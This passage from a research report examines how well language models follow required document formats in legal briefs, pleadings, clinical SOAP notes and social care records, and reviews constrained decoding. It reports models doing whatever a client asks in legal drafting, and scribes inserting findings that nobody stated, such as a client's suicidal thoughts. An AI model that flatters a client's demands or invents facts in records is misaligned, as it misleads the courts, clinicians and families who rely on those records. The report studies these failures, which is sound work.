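Claude Opus 5 with the program got 91.4% of court-document citations right. At that rate, a brief with ten citations would have all of them right about 41% of the time. Requiring every citation to be perfect is stricter than the standard most courts apply, since a judge is unlikely to reject a brief over one misplaced comma. But somebody has to check every citation, because a wrong comma and a wrong court each count as one error in these figures.

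The method works only where somebody can turn the rules into code. Dahl and Martínez suggest tax law and administrative manuals as other candidates. In the invented visit record, a program could write the five headings and the dates this way, but it could not decide whether "She looked unkempt" is an observation.

### Drafting a whole document

Pleadings and petitions also have a required structure, and three studies of drafting come to very different conclusions about whether models can produce it.

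The bleakest comes from India, where only an Advocate-on-Record may file a case in the Supreme Court. Lawyers qualify by passing four written papers, one of them on drafting. Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, tested three models on the other papers but dropped drafting after a pilot, in which an examiner marked a draft by Gemini 2.5 Pro "not evaluable". The examiner listed these defects among others:

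- the title of the case and the list of parties were missing or malformed;
- the requests to the court were not in the prescribed order;
- affidavit and signature blocks were missing or in the wrong place;
- there were no page numbers, line numbers or proper margins;
- references to the court's rules were wrong or absent.

Juvekar and colleagues argue that this one draft is enough to show the models' limits in drafting. It shows that a strong model of 2025 could fail badly, but a single draft cannot establish how often that happens. The conditions were also unfavorable. The prompt told the model to follow "proper legal drafting format" but did not itself set out the court's template. And a model that returns plain text cannot set margins, even if it has learned the rules.

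On the other three papers, five examiners compared the models' answers with those of the exam's top scorer. They complained of digressions, which they called "slop", and of long general paragraphs where the exam calls for short points. Some answers opened with phrases such as "As an aspiring Advocate on Record", although the prompts prohibited such commentary. The models' default register seems partly responsible, but the prompts also contributed by telling the models to "be verbose".

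*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025) reports a much better result. Five models and a lawyer with one year's experience each drafted a consumer complaint about an insect in a restaurant drink. All six received a template from India's Consumer Protection Act and an instruction to write in paragraphs, without points or headings. Law students then rated the drafts from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, accuracy and comprehensiveness, without knowing who had written them. Claude 3 got the highest average, with the lawyer close behind at about 3.9 for accuracy and comprehensiveness. The students praised Claude's formatting, and 61% thought a person had written its draft, the same share as for the lawyer's.

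However, none of the three ratings measured whether a draft followed the template. One criticism of Llama 2's draft was that it lacked "crucial headings", which the instructions had banned. So a draft could lose marks for following the rules, and a high rating is weak evidence that Claude followed them. The study also used models from April 2024 and only one draft from each.

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu et al., 2026) uses a larger set of 40 drafting tasks based on Chinese legal practice. The model reads a client's rambling account, with wrong legal terms and unreasonable demands, and must decide whether to write a statement of claim or a defense. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task that gives formal presentation less than 10% of the weight. Separate penalties deduct 10 points for each of several faults, such as breaking the statutory format, using loose wording or leaving out an essential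 element like the parties' details.

GPT-5 scored 68.5% of the available marks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.3% and GPT-4o only 17.9%. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 66.1%, but it was also the judge, so it graded its own drafts. The paper gives GPT-5.2 the top score of 68.6%, but that model's separate scores for claims and defenses average about 61%, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

Most models did worse on claims than on defenses. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the models' habit of doing whatever the client asks, such as suing on behalf of someone who has no right to sue. Such a claim can fail even if its form is perfect.

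The three studies disagree partly because their markers treated defects of form differently. The Indian examiner refused to mark the draft, Hemrajani's students gave an overall impression, and the Chinese rubric deducted points from a score that mostly measures legal substance. The kind of form also matters, because most current models can write in paragraphs without headings when asked, as the experiments on trained habits showed, while a Supreme Court petition needs several blocks in a set order and a page layout. Hemrajani also supplied the template. None of the three studies reports how many drafts complied in full, so a score of 68.5% could mean that nearly all the drafts were in proper form or that few were.

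### A pleading that a court refused

A court can refuse a draft that breaks its rules. In *Barron v BT Funds Management Ltd (Leave to File)*, Stewart (2026), a judge of the Federal Court of Australia, refused on August 28 to let an applicant file a new statement of claim. The judgment's summary includes the words "AI slop". The applicant was suing the trustee of his pension fund and an insurer over disability claims. He had no lawyer, according to Romero in *Court refuses "AI slop" filing in TAL disability insurance case*.

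*Federal Court denies leave to file pleading called 'AI slop'* (Carolino, 2026) describes a proposed pleading of 400 paragraphs over 33 pages, in a very small font with single spacing. It was meant to replace a version of 56 paragraphs over 16 pages, which the judge had struck out in June and criticized for repetition. The applicant confirmed at the hearing that he had produced the replacement with generative AI.

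The new pleading broke two of the court's rules. One requires consecutively numbered paragraphs, which the first few pages lacked. The other, rule 16.02(2)(d), prohibits pleadings likely to cause prejudice, embarrassment or delay. The judge found that this one would, because it was highly repetitive, long-winded, confusing and very difficult to follow. It also contained 112 references to the names of files on the applicant's computer. Some of those documents were in evidence under different names, so the references meant nothing to the court.

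The judge held that the pleading also fell short of paragraphs 1.3, 1.4 and 2.1 of the Federal Court of Australia's practice note on generative AI. But he accepted that careful use of these tools could help people present their cases. The defects of form delayed the applicant's case, but the judge let it continue because the applicant might have a reasonable claim under an older version of the insurance policy.

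A short program could have found the unnumbered paragraphs and the filenames before the applicant filed anything. The repetition is harder to detect, because a pleading can restate the same allegation in different words. It was also the more serious defect, since it made the document unusable even where the numbering was correct.

A case like this is weak evidence of how well models follow court rules, because judgments seldom record what a litigant typed into the model. If the applicant never gave it the rules, pasting them in might have fixed the numbering. If he did, the model failed to apply them, and he would have needed something else, such as a checking program or a lawyer. People without lawyers also filed long and confusing pleadings before language models existed, so the model may not be the only cause.

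Court cases don't show how often models fail either, because judges have no reason to mention that a model drafted a pleading that meets the rules. Court offices could measure this rate by recording how many documents they return for defects of form and asking everyone who files whether they used a model and which rules they gave it.

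## Clinical notes and social care records

A court office can send back a badly formed pleading, but a clinical note or a social worker's record usually goes straight into a file, where the next reader relies on it. The most harmful mistakes of form in these records are often hard to see, because a fact under the wrong heading doesn't look wrong.

### What belongs in a SOAP note

Clinicians in many health fields write up each visit as a SOAP note, named after its four headings: subjective, objective, assessment and plan. The first two separate what the patient reports from what the clinician sees or measures. *Practice Direction 32* similarly separates what a witness knows from what the witness has heard.

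Imagine a short consultation. A patient tells a doctor, "My chest has been tight since Tuesday, and my daughter says I wheeze at night." The patient doesn't think there has been a fever but hasn't checked. The doctor listens to the patient's chest, mentions a wheeze on both sides, says that it could be asthma, prescribes an inhaler and asks the patient to come back in two weeks. Here are two invented drafts of the note:

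| Heading | What belongs there | A fluent draft | A faithful draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Symptoms, history and concerns that the patient reports | Chest tightness for several days. | Chest tight since Tuesday. Daughter reports wheezing at night. Patient does not think there has been a fever but has not checked. |
| Objective | Examination findings, measurements and test results | Wheezing at night. Wheeze on both sides of chest. Afebrile. Heart sounds normal. | Wheeze on both sides of chest. |
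| Assessment | The clinician's impression or diagnosis | Asthma. | Possible asthma. |
| Plan | Treatment, tests and follow-up | Inhaler. Avoid known triggers. Review in two weeks. | Inhaler. Review in two weeks. |

The fluent draft has the right headings in the right order, but it puts the daughter's report of wheezing at night under "Objective", as though the doctor had heard it. It also uses "afebrile", meaning without fever, which presents the patient's guess as a finding. It records normal heart sounds, although nobody mentioned the heart. Notes of chest examinations often include that phrase, so it is a likely continuation, but a later reader may decide from it that the heart doesn't need checking.

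A program could confirm that the note has the four headings, but a person or a model judge would have to compare the note with the conversation to find any of these errors.

### A test on 326 consultations

*When Reasoning Hurts* (Faisal, May 2026) tested three models with a prompt that amounts to a small specification. The prompt required the headers S, O, A and P, once each and in that order, with no introduction, bullets or extra headings. The models could use only what the dialogue stated, and the prompt expressly ruled out added normal findings and invented diagnoses. An empty section had to read "No information provided", which is close to rule 8 of the visit record.

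The 326 dialogues came from three collections: 250 were synthetic, 66 were role-played visits and ten were mock primary-care consultations. Each model wrote every note under four conditions, with its built-in reasoning on or off, and with or without an example. The example was a dialogue and its finished note, which a search program retrieved from the same collection. These are the average scores:

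| Model | Prompt alone | With an example | With reasoning | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.454 | 0.484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.498 | 0.517 | 0.494 | 0.506 |

Each score combines seven measures of how closely a note resembles a reference note, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean half the note was wrong. Some of them count shared words and phrases, so a faithful note that uses different words scores lower on those.

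Reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score by 0.061 and barely affected the other two models. Two model judges, grading the notes from 1 to 5, also gave GPT-5.4 lower grades with reasoning on. Its average fell from 4.10 to 3.28 with one judge and from 4.70 to 3.62 with the other. The size of the drop is uncertain because Faisal weighted the three collections equally, so the ten mock consultations, where GPT-5.4 did worst, count as much as the 250 synthetic ones. But its score also fell on both larger collections. The margin of error around the score was about four times as wide with reasoning on, which suggests that reasoning made some notes much worse and left others almost unchanged.

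Faisal doesn't establish why this happened. The result fits an earlier study the paper cites, in which 86% of 95 models did worse on clinical text when they wrote out their reasoning. But it seems to conflict with the ComplexIF benchmark, where reasoning helped a model satisfy awkward format rules. Those rules require counting and planning, whereas a SOAP note mostly requires the model to copy the right facts and stop. Extra reasoning may give it more chances to infer things.

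Adding an example note to the written rules, the combination agencies usually supply, brought small gains, between 0.012 and 0.019 with reasoning off. Part of the gain may only reflect wording closer to the reference note, since the example came from the same collection and the two probably share a house style. But with reasoning off, one judge scored all three models slightly lower when they had an example, and the other scored two higher and one lower.

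None of these figures measures whether the notes followed the required form. Faisal concludes that the task appears to reward "format adherence", but reports no separate score for it. The paper lists the note's organization among the things the judges rated, but the judge prompt it prints covers only clinical correctness. A short program could have counted the notes with four headers in the right order and no bullets. Frontier models would probably do well on this measure, since most of them easily drop bullets on request.

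### Whether a model knows the local rules

Faisal gave the models all the rules. Clinicians often leave them out of their prompts, but the note must still follow whatever the local health system currently requires. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on Australia's requirements, including which drugs the government subsidizes and for whom, which billing codes a doctor can combine, and when children are due for vaccines.

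The benchmark has 142 questions, each a short case with one answer that a program can check. Every model answered each question under two conditions:

- In the blind condition, it saw only the question.
- In the rule-supplied condition, it also saw the exact clause that contains the rule.

If a model gets the answer wrong without seeing the clause but right when shown it, the model could apply the rule but did not produce it unaided. If the answer is still wrong with the clause, the model has failed to apply a rule it was given.

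Blind scores ranged from 51.5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. Epstein could classify 3,398 pairs of answers, and 791 of these included at least one wrong answer. In 684 of those (86%), the clause turned a wrong answer into a right one. With the clause, every model scored at least 90% on these questions. Ten of the models also answered the questions with web search instead of the clause, and all ten improved, to between 84% and 95%.

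This effect is far bigger than that of *The Bluebook*'s rules on legal citations. Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the gap. Epstein supplied one clause and asked for one decision, while the citation test supplied long extracts from the manual and required an exact match. Some of Epstein's clauses also contain the answer word for word, but even on questions where they don't, supplying the clause fixed 81% of failures.

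Supplying the clause did not always help. One clause made an exception for "exceptional circumstances", but 13 of the 28 models still chose the answer that no exception applied. On five questions where the immunization guideline gives no directive, 82% of blind answers also gave one. A clinician who asks for a plan could therefore get a firm recommendation that isn't in any guideline.

Out-of-date rules were a common source of error. Of the 153 wrong answers from July that Epstein traced, 66% stated an older Australian rule, 22% a foreign rule and 12% a rule that didn't exist. All 28 models were wrong on a question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults, but right when given the relevant clause. Pasting rules into a prompt only works if somebody keeps them current. Epstein's own answer key for a question about rheumatic fever used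 a 2017 source that a later guideline had replaced, so 19 models that gave the current answer were at first marked wrong.

A checker can also easily reject a correct answer because of its format. In an early version of the benchmark, the checker rejected "the entire limb" because the key read "entire_limb". After Epstein replaced free-text answers with lists of options on nine such questions, the number of pairs counted as wrong under both conditions fell from 168 to 77, although some of that drop may have come from the lists making the questions easier.

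One general practitioner wrote all the answer keys for AusClinBench, and nobody has reviewed them independently. There is no score for human clinicians, so 92.7% could be better or worse than ordinary practice. More importantly for anyone drafting records, AusClinBench requires answers in a fixed form and never a note, and Kruthof found that a model that can state a rule may not follow it when writing.

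### What clinicians do with the drafts

*Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg, 2025) reports on a pilot at KidsAbility, a children's rehabilitation center in Ontario. Ten occupational therapists used Microsoft's Copilot and a small Llama 3 model fine-tuned on the center's old notes to turn their rough session notes into SOAP notes, spending three weeks with each tool. The researchers interviewed these therapists before and after the pilot. They also interviewed ten colleagues who had not taken part, once each.

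The therapists described errors much like those in the invented consultation. One said the tool left the subjective section empty and put the family's updates under the plan. Another found that the output presented a family's reports as the therapist's own observations, and that both models dropped recommendations. A third had written that a child was anxious, which became "has anxiety" in the draft. That looks like a diagnosis, and the therapist said they could not write it.

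One therapist saved no time because of "editing everything to go back to my usual format". Another gave up on the tool for half to three-quarters of notes. But the "usual format" was partly personal, since therapists at the center kept their own templates and phrases. One complained that the drafts didn't have their "sound". A draft could meet the regulator's requirement for a progress note and still annoy the person who has to sign it. An agency that hears complaints about format should find out which ones concern a binding convention.

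Some therapists also didn't trust the tool with rough notes, so they typed nearly finished SOAP notes and used the model to tidy them, which removed most of the benefit.

This is a study of opinions at one center. The center's own staff recruited the participants, nobody counted errors in the notes, and the fine-tuned model was small even for its time. The study shows that misplaced facts occur in real use and take up clinicians' time, but not how often they occur.

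*A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (Morse, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more positive account, with far more users. An ambient scribe is a program that listens to a visit and drafts the note. More than 540 clinicians at Included Health, an American telehealth company, had used its GPT-4o scribe at least once, and 94% of survey respondents said it reduced their mental load during visits. All the researchers work for the company.

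They also compared drafts with the versions clinicians filed, which comes closer to measuring editing. In the section on the history of the illness, drafts averaged 1,215 characters and filed versions 1,169, about 4% shorter. A program that compares meanings scored the two versions as 0.97 similar, where 1 is identical. Morse and colleagues infer that clinicians mostly trimmed. That is plausible, but additions and cuts cancel out in a comparison of lengths, and the similarity score would hardly change if a clinician corrected "has anxiety" back to "was anxious". Busy clinicians may also have filed errors they didn't notice.

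The scribe's design may partly explain why it was better received. It drafts the main parts of the note in separate requests and a program joins them, so a part is unlikely to go missing. It also leaves the objective section to the clinician, because that section depends mainly on observation and physical examination. A recording doesn't capture findings that nobody says aloud, such as what a doctor hears when listening to a heart. Leaving the section out removes the most obvious place for the model to invent a normal finding.

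Trimming can also remove relevant information. When the company tried using a small fine-tuned model to shorten the history by 17%, the model cut repetition but also some pertinent negatives, which are relevant symptoms the patient said they didn't have. A phrase like "no chest pain" is vital when it records what the patient said, though it would be padding if nobody had asked.

Many errors start in transcription, before the model writes the note. On mock consultations, the company's transcription program made about 26 word errors for every 100 words, and 21 when it had a list of common medical terms. In August 2026 the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found that AI scribes in the National Health Service were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). Rules about a note's form will not catch the wrong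 drug under the right heading.

### Social workers and transcription tools

Dozens of English councils are piloting similar tools for social care, which record a meeting and summarize it in what Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, call "standardised templates". The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, studied their use in *Scribe and Prejudice*, published in February 2026. The fieldwork covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland and ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organization that advises on social care law. Oliver Bruff, one of the Institute's researchers, described 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, in a webinar transcribed as CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

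Most of the social workers saved time. Some halved the time they spent on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Several finished work at a normal hour for the first time in years. At the same webinar, the head of social work in Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish council, said that staff in a pilot had saved up to nine hours a week on average. The council had trained 1,100 people by then, and about 300 used the tool regularly.

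In Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, some social workers also say the tools have improved their records by producing fuller notes, with things they might have forgotten. But fuller notes can include irrelevant details. Bruff mentioned a document with details of the weather and a family's pets, when what mattered was that the parents' arguments were distressing their child. A word limit like rule 4 would force the model to leave some details out, but it wouldn't ensure that the model kept the important ones.

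In the worst error in the study, a tool recorded that a client had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, which had never come up in the conversation. The social worker noticed the error and removed it. Others found wrong names in records, including in a child's file that a colleague had not proofread properly.

The quality of the records therefore depends on how carefully social workers check them, and this varied widely. Some went through each document line by line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring mistakes, then pasted the text into the council's system. The people Bruff's team interviewed were confident about their own records but worried about their colleagues', which suggests that some were too confident.

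Requiring social workers to re-enter a scribe's notes may make the check more thorough, because somebody has to read every line. *Making Visible, Making Invisible* describes an experiment in South Korea in which four social workers used a scribe for two weeks and had to re-enter its notes into their existing systems. They found and corrected errors as they did so. Re-entry is slow, though, and four people are too few to prove much.

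### The tone of the record and the person's own words

Professional Social Work reported that several social workers told the Institute the drafts were "very academic and very formal" and "not as person-centred" as they should be. Person-centered writing treats people as individuals with views and lives, rather than as cases. One social worker called the way a tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. These complaints fit what researchers have measured in models' default register.

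Asking the tool for a warmer redraft is risky because the model may change the content along with the form, as the chatbot did with the lawyer's citation. Asking for a more personal tone can also lead it to add feelings and phrases that nobody expressed. Rule 6 requires the person's own words, so a stiff draft with accurate quotations is better than a warm one with invented quotations.

Quotations are easy to check against a recording if it still exists. The legal charity JUSTICE says that some transcription tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard, and that others fill in gaps left by silence or poor sound (Legal Futures, *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*). A council with a rule like rule 6 would need to keep the audio at least until somebody has checked the quotations against it.

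Recordings can also distort what counts as evidence. The South Korean social workers began to weigh the recording and the tool's citations against what they had seen themselves, and they gave the recording a certain authority. An audio tool on the visit to Ada Okafor would have captured her remark about not wanting anybody else to come in. But it would have missed the clean kitchen and the four unopened letters, which make up the whole "Observations" section, unless Ruth Lane had mentioned them aloud.

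Wording can slant a record without breaking any rule in the template. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental health problems, compared with men's, when it summarized case notes. A record could have this fault even with five correct headings, the right date format and a valid risk level, and nobody would find it by reading one record at a time.

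### How little is known about casework templates

There is very little controlled evidence on casework templates. None of the social care studies described here scored AI-written records against each rule in an agency's template, or compared them with records staff had written themselves. Bruff said it is difficult to tell how often errors occur, because councils evaluate the tools separately and tend to measure time saved. A few councils studied quality in depth, but others wanted to and couldn't afford it.

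Jed Meers and colleagues did run a randomized experiment, which Meers described at the CELCIS webinar, but it measured attitudes. They gave English carers different versions of a story about a care assessment. The carers' opinion of the process fell sharply when the story didn't mention a social worker checking the tool's summary. When it did mention a check, the tool scored higher than handwritten notes on some questions, such as transparency, and lower on others, such as privacy.

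In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) used language models to read, but not write, case notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The agency's Service Plan would be hard to fill in correctly because it separates objectives, long-term goals such as a home where the parents resolve conflicts in a healthy way, from activities, short-term steps such as a parent learning to control his anger. Each can have a reason, and the plan needs agreed timeframes. The models could help track progress toward these goals, but they missed developments that take a social worker's judgment to recognize. A model that drafted such a plan would need some of the same judgment to decide whether a goal is an objective or an activity.

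Social workers are adopting AI ahead of this research. In a survey of 1,179 American social workers, the Moritz Center for Societal Impact (2026) found that AI is quickly becoming a routine part of the job, with little clear guidance on using it ethically. Bruff's talk described some British councils that ban transcription tools from statutory work and others that use them for it as much as they can. Neither group has much evidence about whether records made with these tools meet the conventions that statutory work requires.

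## Constrained decoding: what a grammar can and cannot enforce

A rule in a prompt only makes a compliant document more likely. Constrained decoding makes some violations impossible by blocking, at each step of generation, every token that would break a formal grammar. For the visit record, it could guarantee five headings in the right order and a risk level from the council's list. The risk level could still be wrong, and researchers disagree about whether blocking tokens makes the content worse.

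### How the mask works

A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings of characters are valid. A schema does the same for named fields, usually in JSON, a standard text format for data. The program that applies the grammar is known as an engine. The process has five steps:

1. Before generation starts, the engine compiles the schema or grammar into a parser, which tracks the point in the grammar that the text has reached.
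2. The language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, as usual.
3. The parser works out which tokens could come next in a valid document, and the engine sets the probability of all the others to zero. This is the mask.
4. The engine renormalizes the remaining probabilities, which means scaling them up so that they add to 1.
5. The program picks a token, the parser moves forward, and steps 2 to 5 repeat until the document is complete.

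If *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, and α is the total probability of all the allowed tokens, the masked probability is

*q*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / α if *t* is allowed, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the model has written "Risk level:" and gives "Low" a probability of 0.5, "Moderate" 0.3, "Medium" 0.1 and "Not" 0.1. Only "Low" and "Medium" fit the council's list, so α, their combined probability, is 0.6. Dividing by α raises "Low" to 0.83 and "Medium" to 0.17. "Moderate" means almost the same as "Medium", but most of its probability goes to "Low" because the scaling doesn't depend on meaning.

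The guarantee covers only documents that reach the end. If the output hits a length limit halfway through, it is still invalid.

An engine also needs the model's probabilities at every step. Geng, Josifoski and colleagues ruled out hosted services such as OpenAI's for this reason in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023). Providers now run the mask themselves, but some support it only for JSON.

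### How engines keep the cost low

Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and Gemma 3 about 262,000. A simple engine would run the parser on every one of them before each token of output. The main engines do much of this work in advance:

- Outlines turns a schema into a finite-state machine, a fixed map of states and permitted moves, and lists the allowed tokens for each state.
- XGrammar sorts the vocabulary, for each parser state, into tokens that are always valid, tokens that never are, and a remainder that depends on the earlier text. Only the remainder needs checking during generation.
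- GreatGramma, which Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) describe in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, compares the vocabulary with the grammar's basic units beforehand, so that it can skip combinations no token could produce.
- PSC works out what the parser's memory must contain for each token to be valid. During generation it reads that memory once per step and fetches a ready-made mask.

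*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced PSC and timed it against other engines. With JSON schemas and Llama 3's vocabulary, PSC took 2.3 microseconds per mask, LLGuidance took 73, and XGrammar took about 26,000.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found much lower overhead with XGrammar. It compiled each schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed four of five models by less than 4%, while Outlines took seconds to compile and slowed four of them by 9% to 13%. The schemas probably account for much of the difference, since Chavan wrote only 14, by hand. A council with a few fixed templates can compile each one once, so speed is unlikely to be a reason to avoid constrained decoding.

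### Why masking differs from choosing among valid documents

The mask gives different results from letting the model write freely many times and keeping only the valid outputs, because the parser checks only whether a token could lead to a valid document, not how likely the model is to write one after that token.

Suppose a social worker's notes describe a visit with little risk, and the correct entry is "Low". The model's first token is "No" with probability 0.9, usually as the start of the invalid entry "No significant risk", and "Low" with probability 0.1. The parser accepts both tokens because the list of valid entries includes "No information recorded". Without the constraint, the model would complete a valid entry only 1% of the time after "No", but 90% of the time after "Low".

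| Entry | Free writing | With the mask | Free writing, valid entries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant risk | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Low to moderate | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Low | 9.0% | 10.0% | 90.9% |
| No information recorded | 0.9% | 90.0% | 9.1% |

The last column divides each valid entry's probability by the total for all valid entries, so 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.009) gives about 91%. With the mask, the model still picks "No" 90% of the time, and the only valid continuation is then "information recorded". As a result, the record wrongly lists information as missing when the notes contain it.

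The same thing can happen when the model assigns every string the same probability. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grammar that allows 00000 and any five-digit string of zeros and ones that starts with 1. Each of the 17 valid strings should come up 1/17 of the time, but masking produces 00000 half the time, because half of all outputs start with 0 and the grammar then allows only more zeros.

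An exact correction would multiply each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely, would then complete a valid document. Nobody can calculate that chance for most grammars. Discarding invalid drafts has the same effect, but would take about ten attempts per valid entry in the risk-level example.

Özgü and colleagues instead train a small program, SHIM, to estimate the chance from the parser's state and the candidate token. They train it on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar. By a standard measure, SHIM's outputs were four to five times closer to the target distribution than those from masking alone, and generating them took at most 25% longer. Methods that correct the distribution by repeated sampling were up to 20 times slower than masking. The tests used database queries and logical formulas, so it's unclear how well SHIM would work on prose.

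Even a perfect correction only restores the model's original relative probabilities for valid documents. Ada Okafor's notes gave no risk level, but a model that is more likely to write "Low" than "No information recorded" will still usually invent one.

### Does the mask make the content worse?

This argument began in 2024, when Tam, Wu and colleagues found that models did worse when they had to reason inside a JSON schema than when they reasoned freely (recounted in Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, *Constrained Decoding*, 2026). The company dottxt, which develops Outlines, replied that the comparison was unfair.

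In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (March 2026), Reddy, Walker and colleagues reported large losses in accuracy in six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. On 500 competition math problems, asking for JSON in the prompt lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and adding the mask lowered it by a further 9 to 28 points. When asked to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 under the mask, one model returned "27", the intermediate value of 2*x* − 1, instead of the answer, 14.

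Reddy and colleagues blame steps where α, which they call the feasible mass, is small. Each step changes the model's distribution by log(1/α), and the changes add up. A model that would naturally begin "The answer is" gives very little probability to the opening brace that JSON requires. Once the mask forces the brace, the model has to continue from an opening it would almost never have written.

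*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, May 2026) found a similar pattern in three models with under two billion parameters. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, and the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. A program that checks only the format would not have detected the drop in accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in October. They tested eleven open models with and without the mask, keeping the prompt and the expected format the same, and constrained decoding consistently matched or beat free decoding.

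Much of the disagreement comes down to whether a correct answer in the wrong format counts:

| Test | What counts as correct | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, 14-billion model, competition math | Correct answer in any format | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| The same | Correct answer in valid format | 47.0% | 47.6% |
| Ray, three small models, short problems | Correct answer in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
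| The same | Correct answer in valid format | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B, school arithmetic | Correct answer in valid format | 0% | 86.7% |

Gemma 2 scored zero without the mask because almost none of its outputs met the format exactly. Nguyen and colleagues counted even correct JSON inside a Markdown code block as a failure. Ordinary software could easily have removed the code block, so the gain of 86.7 points is weak evidence about the model's arithmetic.

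The risk-level example shows the same effect. A strict checker that counts only "Low" as correct would pass 9% of entries without the mask and 10% with it, so the mask seems to help a little. A human reader would also accept "No significant risk". By that reader's standard, the mask cuts accuracy from about 98% to 10%.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the mask can't make a correct, valid answer less likely. Masking divides the probability of each valid output by the product of the α values from each step. None is greater than 1, so the probability stays the same or rises. The proof assumes that the prompt stays the same and that the schema allows the correct answer. A risk-level field that accepts only Low, Medium and High breaks the second condition whenever the notes give no level. The model may then invent a value, as models did in Usman's experiments when filling a closed field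 for a customer's sentiment.

A well-chosen schema can also make the content more accurate. In one puzzle, the model had to join the last letters of four names. Enforcing JSON for the final answer left Llama 3 8B's accuracy at 53.6%, but accuracy rose to 71.0% when the schema also required exactly four letters. A closed list of risk levels could help in the same way, as long as it includes the value for missing information.

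One result doesn't fit the explanation about scoring. Ray had a 1.5-billion-parameter model turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid with or without the mask, but accuracy fell from 91.5% without it to 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors were wrong meeting lengths, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

The proof above shows that a mask allowing the correct free outputs could not have caused this drop on its own. The two versions may have used different prompts, since the prompt that Ray prints doesn't name the required fields, yet the free outputs matched them every time. The engine may also have blocked the spacing or field order that the model would otherwise have produced. Either way, an agency needs to test its whole setup, because a valid form can easily contain a wrong number.

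### The cost of asking for a format

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) also find in *The Format Tax* that formatting can lower accuracy, but they attribute most of the loss to the prompt. They tested six open-weight models on math, science and logic problems in four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a typesetting language. Just asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and applying the mask lowered it by another 1.6.

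Scoring can't explain why they disagree with Reddy and colleagues, since both studies gave credit for correct answers in a broken format. But the average over four formats hides part of the mask's effect. For math in JSON, the closest match to Reddy and colleagues' test, the mask lowered the scores of three of the six models by a further 6 to 11 points. Reddy and colleagues also used an older generation of models, which may have had less training on JSON.

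Three newer hosted models, however, lost essentially nothing when asked for a format: Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. The losses therefore matter most to an agency that runs a small model on its own computers for privacy. None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026.

The kind of task matters too. Chavan's 14 tasks mostly involved filling in fields, some of them from a business card or a receipt, which is much closer to writing a visit record than solving competition math is. The mask made every output valid and generally improved the content. With XGrammar, Llama 3.2 1B's content score rose from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. On the receipt, two other models stored prices as text until the mask forced them to write numbers, and the numbers were correct.

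The schema still allowed some errors. In a task that needed a web search and an email, the smallest model requested only the search. Another model produced both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A visit record with a section like that could pass every format check.

Lee and colleagues also tested writing, which matters more for professional documents. A model judge scored answers to 500 writing tasks, and asking for LaTeX, without applying a mask, lowered the scores of five models by 4.8 to 15.7 points. Stripping out the markup before judging made little difference, so the prose itself had probably gotten worse.

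### Drafting first, formatting second

The studies on both sides of the dispute recommend much the same remedy, which is to let the model work out the content before it has to follow the format. Reddy and colleagues call their version draft-conditioned constrained decoding:

1. The model writes a free draft.
2. The draft goes into the prompt alongside the original request.
3. The model writes the final version under the mask.

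The method works by raising α. When the context includes a draft containing the answer, the model gives the required format a much higher probability, so the mask changes its predictions less. On school arithmetic, accuracy rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for the smallest model and from 86.4% to 95.2% for the largest. On competition math, the largest model rose from 47.6% to 58.6%, still well below the 76.0% it reached with a plain prompt and no mask.

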